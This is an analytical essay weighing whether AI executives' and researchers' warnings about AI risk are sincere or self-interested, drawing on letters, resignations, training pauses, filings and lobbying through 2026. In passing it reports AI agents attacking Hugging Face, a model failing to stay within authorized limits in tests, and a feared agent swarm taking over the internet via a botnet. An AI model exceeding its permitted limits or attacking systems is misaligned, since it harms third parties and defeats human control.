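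Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, made two objections. He said he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, and thought it more likely to help people survive pandemics and climate change. In October 2023 he also told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The first objection is about the danger itself, so the signatories' motives don't settle it. The second could explain why the executives signed, but not why the professors did. Ng has a stake too, since he now invests in AI start-ups that strict laws could hurt.

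Hinton replied that his case didn't fit Ng's theory. He had left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly, which someone with a grudge would be unlikely to say. Leaving was easier for him than it would have been for a young engineer, because he was past the usual retirement age and had already made money by selling a company to Google. But he had no product to promote and no rivals to burden, so sincere belief is the best explanation of his warning, though he could still be wrong, as he was about radiologists.

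### Contracts that kept people quiet

Most employees can't speak as freely as Hinton. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The terms also forbade them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, refused to sign, and said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

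Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it wouldn't cancel their shares. Kokotajlo's refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

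In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried the signatories was legal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

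The anonymous signatures are hard to explain as marketing or a bid for attention. These signatories may have feared losing their jobs or shares, but believed in the warning strongly enough to overcome some of that fear. However, readers couldn't check what they had seen, and the letter described general dangers rather than particular events.

### A letter the companies could welcome

Two years later, in July 2026, far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, whose website lists the names of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia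 Zhao.

The letter's wording helps explain why so many people signed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without wanting a slowdown now and without accepting any particular account of the danger. Signatories' comments confirm this. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what the tools should look like and hopes they won't be excessive. The letter is good evidence that many insiders think AI research may soon speed up dangerously, but it doesn't show that all 1,171 signatories expect a catastrophe.

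Signing was also much safer than it had been in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Meta declined to comment, so Zhao may have taken a slightly bigger risk than Pachocki.

Either sincere belief or self-interest could explain the request. A worried researcher would want every company to slow down together, because one that slowed alone would fall behind. But the leading companies could also profit from slowing down together, since each could spend less on competing without losing its position. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so some signatories may have been influenced more by a recent event than by any long-held view.

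### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that his post had more than 115 million views within days. He had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He told Mills that, without shares, he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Mills contrasts him with Google researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares.

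He probably wasn't trying to market Anthropic, given what he gave up. The amount isn't public, though, and a researcher with three years' experience at OpenAI and Anthropic could easily find another well-paid job. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would lose value if investors took his warning about the whole industry seriously. This is another reason to think he meant it. He benefited from the enormous audience, but he can't have counted on it.

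Coxon's testimony is strongest on what his colleagues believe. In the longer text of his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he writes that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express their fears in private. If so, their public warnings are milder than their real opinions, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. He also says that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them but believe they have to win the race because nobody else will act responsibly.

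Coxon is a weaker witness to misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes his accusation that "neither company is acting responsibly", but he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. The two statements are consistent if he thinks racing is irresponsible in itself. If so, the accusation is his judgment of a strategy, on which he has no special authority, and not a report of something he saw.

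The reply of a colleague who stayed may be stronger evidence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI do what its developers intend (alignment science), wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger knows the state of that research better than almost anyone, and his admission could embarrass his employer shortly before a share sale. Anthropic's reputation for candour probably made the admission less risky for him than it would have been at a more secretive company.

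### Amodei's call to slow down

Three days after Mills's interview with Coxon, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Readers will be able to check part of this prediction by September 2027.

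His plan had three steps. The first, and the only one Anthropic committed to, was to admit embedded evaluators. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and the third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed and promised to match the first step. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's alternative would still allow companies to race to develop those capabilities in private.

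Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His financial interest doesn't explain his position, because a critic could derive either position from it. Meta is behind the leaders, so a slowdown might prevent it from catching up, but a limit that applied only to the most advanced companies would help it catch up.

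Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes interpretations of Amodei's essay that ranged from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal far too weak for the danger. Alberto took Amodei at his word because the proposal could be examined whatever its motive. That is sensible for someone judging the plan, but it doesn't help someone who can't judge the danger and has to decide how much weight to give Amodei's fear of it.

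### What the companies gave up

If executives fear AI, their actions should show it, and in 2026 OpenAI acted partly as a worried company would. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

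Shelving a finished model loses sales, so the marketing explanation doesn't predict it. The explanation that companies want to protect themselves from blame does predict it, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company and a US senator had opened an inquiry. A company that thought extinction impossible might still hold back a model that could lead to lawsuits. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took this model's faults seriously, but we can't infer much from it about whether its executives expect a catastrophe. OpenAI could also keep using the model internally, so it would lose income without necessarily falling behind its competitors.

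In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Axios reports that it raised $30 billion the same month. A company that cared only about money would have dropped the promise, but so would one that sincerely believed that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone more careless. Amodei's defenders can make that second argument, but it can be used to defend almost any decision to continue development as caution, so it becomes weaker evidence of his sincerity each time they use it.

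On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced a costlier step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That makes avoiding blame a less plausible motive than it is for OpenAI's pauses.

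Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. A day earlier, its rival Google DeepMind had credited a leap by its Gemini models to AI's work on its own improvement.

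If the leading companies are three months apart, as Amodei's remarks suggest, a six-week delay is nearly half of that lead. But in September he had argued for an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. UA.News also reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which made up for some of the lost time.

The most detailed sceptical account is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a blogger who pays to use Anthropic's products. He objects that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. He still believes the company delayed something, because its October filing to investors had already listed a delay of more than a month among its risks, and false statements in such filings carry legal penalties. So Anthropic chose when to advertise the delay but didn't invent it for the November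 headlines.

The blogger also finds a pattern in the dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of two other models ten days before the share sale. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company with 20 launches and funding events spread evenly over a year has one about every 18 days, so an essay published on any day will fall within about nine days of one. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the day of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the warning.

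| Act | Cost to those who did it | Explanations it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Executives sign the 2023 statement | Almost none | All five |
| Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's terms | Most of his family's wealth, as he then expected | Sincere belief |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise | Some of its reputation for caution | Commercial interest, or belief that rivals are more dangerous |
| Coxon leaves before his shares vest | Shares of unknown value | Sincere belief, perhaps with a wish for attention |
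| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Sincere belief, protection from blame |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks in a close race | Sincere belief, and marketing if the real cost is small |

METR's researchers inside Anthropic could make the last row more informative by publishing how many staff and computers the company took away from building more capable models. Outsiders would then no longer have to rely on Amodei's account of what the company gave up.

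### What Anthropic told investors and Congress

A company that used fear to raise money should have emphasized that fear in the document offering its shares. The risk section of Anthropic's filing fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But many of those pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping staff, and Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Naming a danger in the filing also makes a company harder to sue if the danger arrives, so a desire for legal protection would explain the list very well.

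In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing line by line and concludes that Anthropic played the danger down. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly and presents the company as much like any other. If he is right, this is strong evidence against the idea that executives warn about AI to raise money, because Anthropic stressed the danger less when asking for money than Amodei did in his essays. It is also evidence against the idea that the company is completely candid, since someone who believed the essays would expect investors to get the same emphasis.

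Thezvi also reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A few weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of that work. He may want a law because Anthropic would fall behind if it stopped alone. Its large contracts for computing power also make stopping harder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one of them will cost about $3.1 billion a month once the supplier delivers all the capacity. During a long pause, Anthropic would still owe that money but have less income to pay it.

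A company's private proposals to legislators are better evidence of what it wants than its public essays, because legislators might adopt the proposals. Tech Trenches, citing Politico's report of 16 October and the leaked text, describes a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

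The draft's rules were mild, which fits a company that wants light rules for itself or one that asks for what it thinks Congress will pass. They don't fit the theory that Anthropic wants harsh rules to crush its rivals. The November proposals are stricter and include government testing and, according to Tech Trenches, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to build the next one. Small start-ups would be exempt, but a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the costs with much less money than Anthropic has. There was no bill at the time of the essay, so the test will be which version Anthropic's lobbyists support once there is one.

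Lobbying records can't settle that question. US law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. MIT Technology Review found that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, as you would expect of a company that had grown much larger and faced more bills.

OpenAI gave up even less with its latest statement than Anthropic did with its proposals. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. UA.News describes the limits as flexible, and Tech Trenches notes that they proposed no number, no deadline and no body to enforce them. Brockman also helped found the political fund Leading the Future. If the fund opposes candidates who want enforceable limits, its spending will be better evidence of his priorities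 than the statement he signed.

### Executives who reassure

People who ask why Amodei warns about AI should also ask why Huang doesn't. Huang sells chips, so he would gain from reassuring people whether or not he believed what he said. Readers should therefore discount his reassurance about as much as a warning from someone who profits from alarm. LeCun was calm about AI before his company existed, just as some executives were alarmed before theirs did.

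Executives can also put money behind their reassurances. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible should be willing to accept full legal liability for one, because he expects never to pay. If he lobbies to limit his company's liability instead, that suggests he is less sure than he says. This test works for a disaster that kills thousands, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Amodei has at least taken a public position on liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's commentary, quotes his view that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause by carelessness.

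Zuckerberg also delayed a Muse model, a more cautious step than his argument against a general slowdown would suggest. The two are compatible, since he may think each company can handle its own risks, but the delay is a reason not to assume he sees no danger.

### Former employees and the people who stay silent

People who leave an AI company give up their salary but may keep other interests. Some keep their shares, as Coxon did with OpenAI's. Kokotajlo's reputation now depends on his forecasts, which gives him a reason to defend them. Others start competing companies, as Amodei and his co-founders did when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with safety as its main selling point. TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* puts Anthropic's value after the share sale at about $1.3 trillion. Nobody could have foreseen that in 2021, but a researcher who leaves today with a warning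 about safety knows that investors may fund a rival focused on it.

The people who speak out are also unrepresentative. Suppose 100 researchers leave a company in one year, and 30 of them think it reckless. If ten of the 30 say so in public and the other 70 see no reason to comment, the public hears ten critics and no defenders, and may conclude that nearly everyone who left was alarmed. If the company then threatens to take back critics' shares, perhaps only two will speak, and the public will hear a fifth as many warnings even though opinion inside the company hasn't changed.

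The views of researchers who still work at AI companies are harder to measure. They may keep quiet because they aren't worried, because they think they can do more good inside, or because they are waiting for their shares. Anonymous surveys would help if someone outside the company ran them and published the questions and the response rate. Until then, the number of public resignations is a poor measure of how many insiders are afraid.

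The share sale may soon change that number. Companies usually bar employees from selling shares for some months after going public. Once Anthropic's staff can sell, they will have less to lose by leaving and criticizing the company. If more of them resign with warnings in 2027, it may be because they are freer to speak, not because they have seen something worse.
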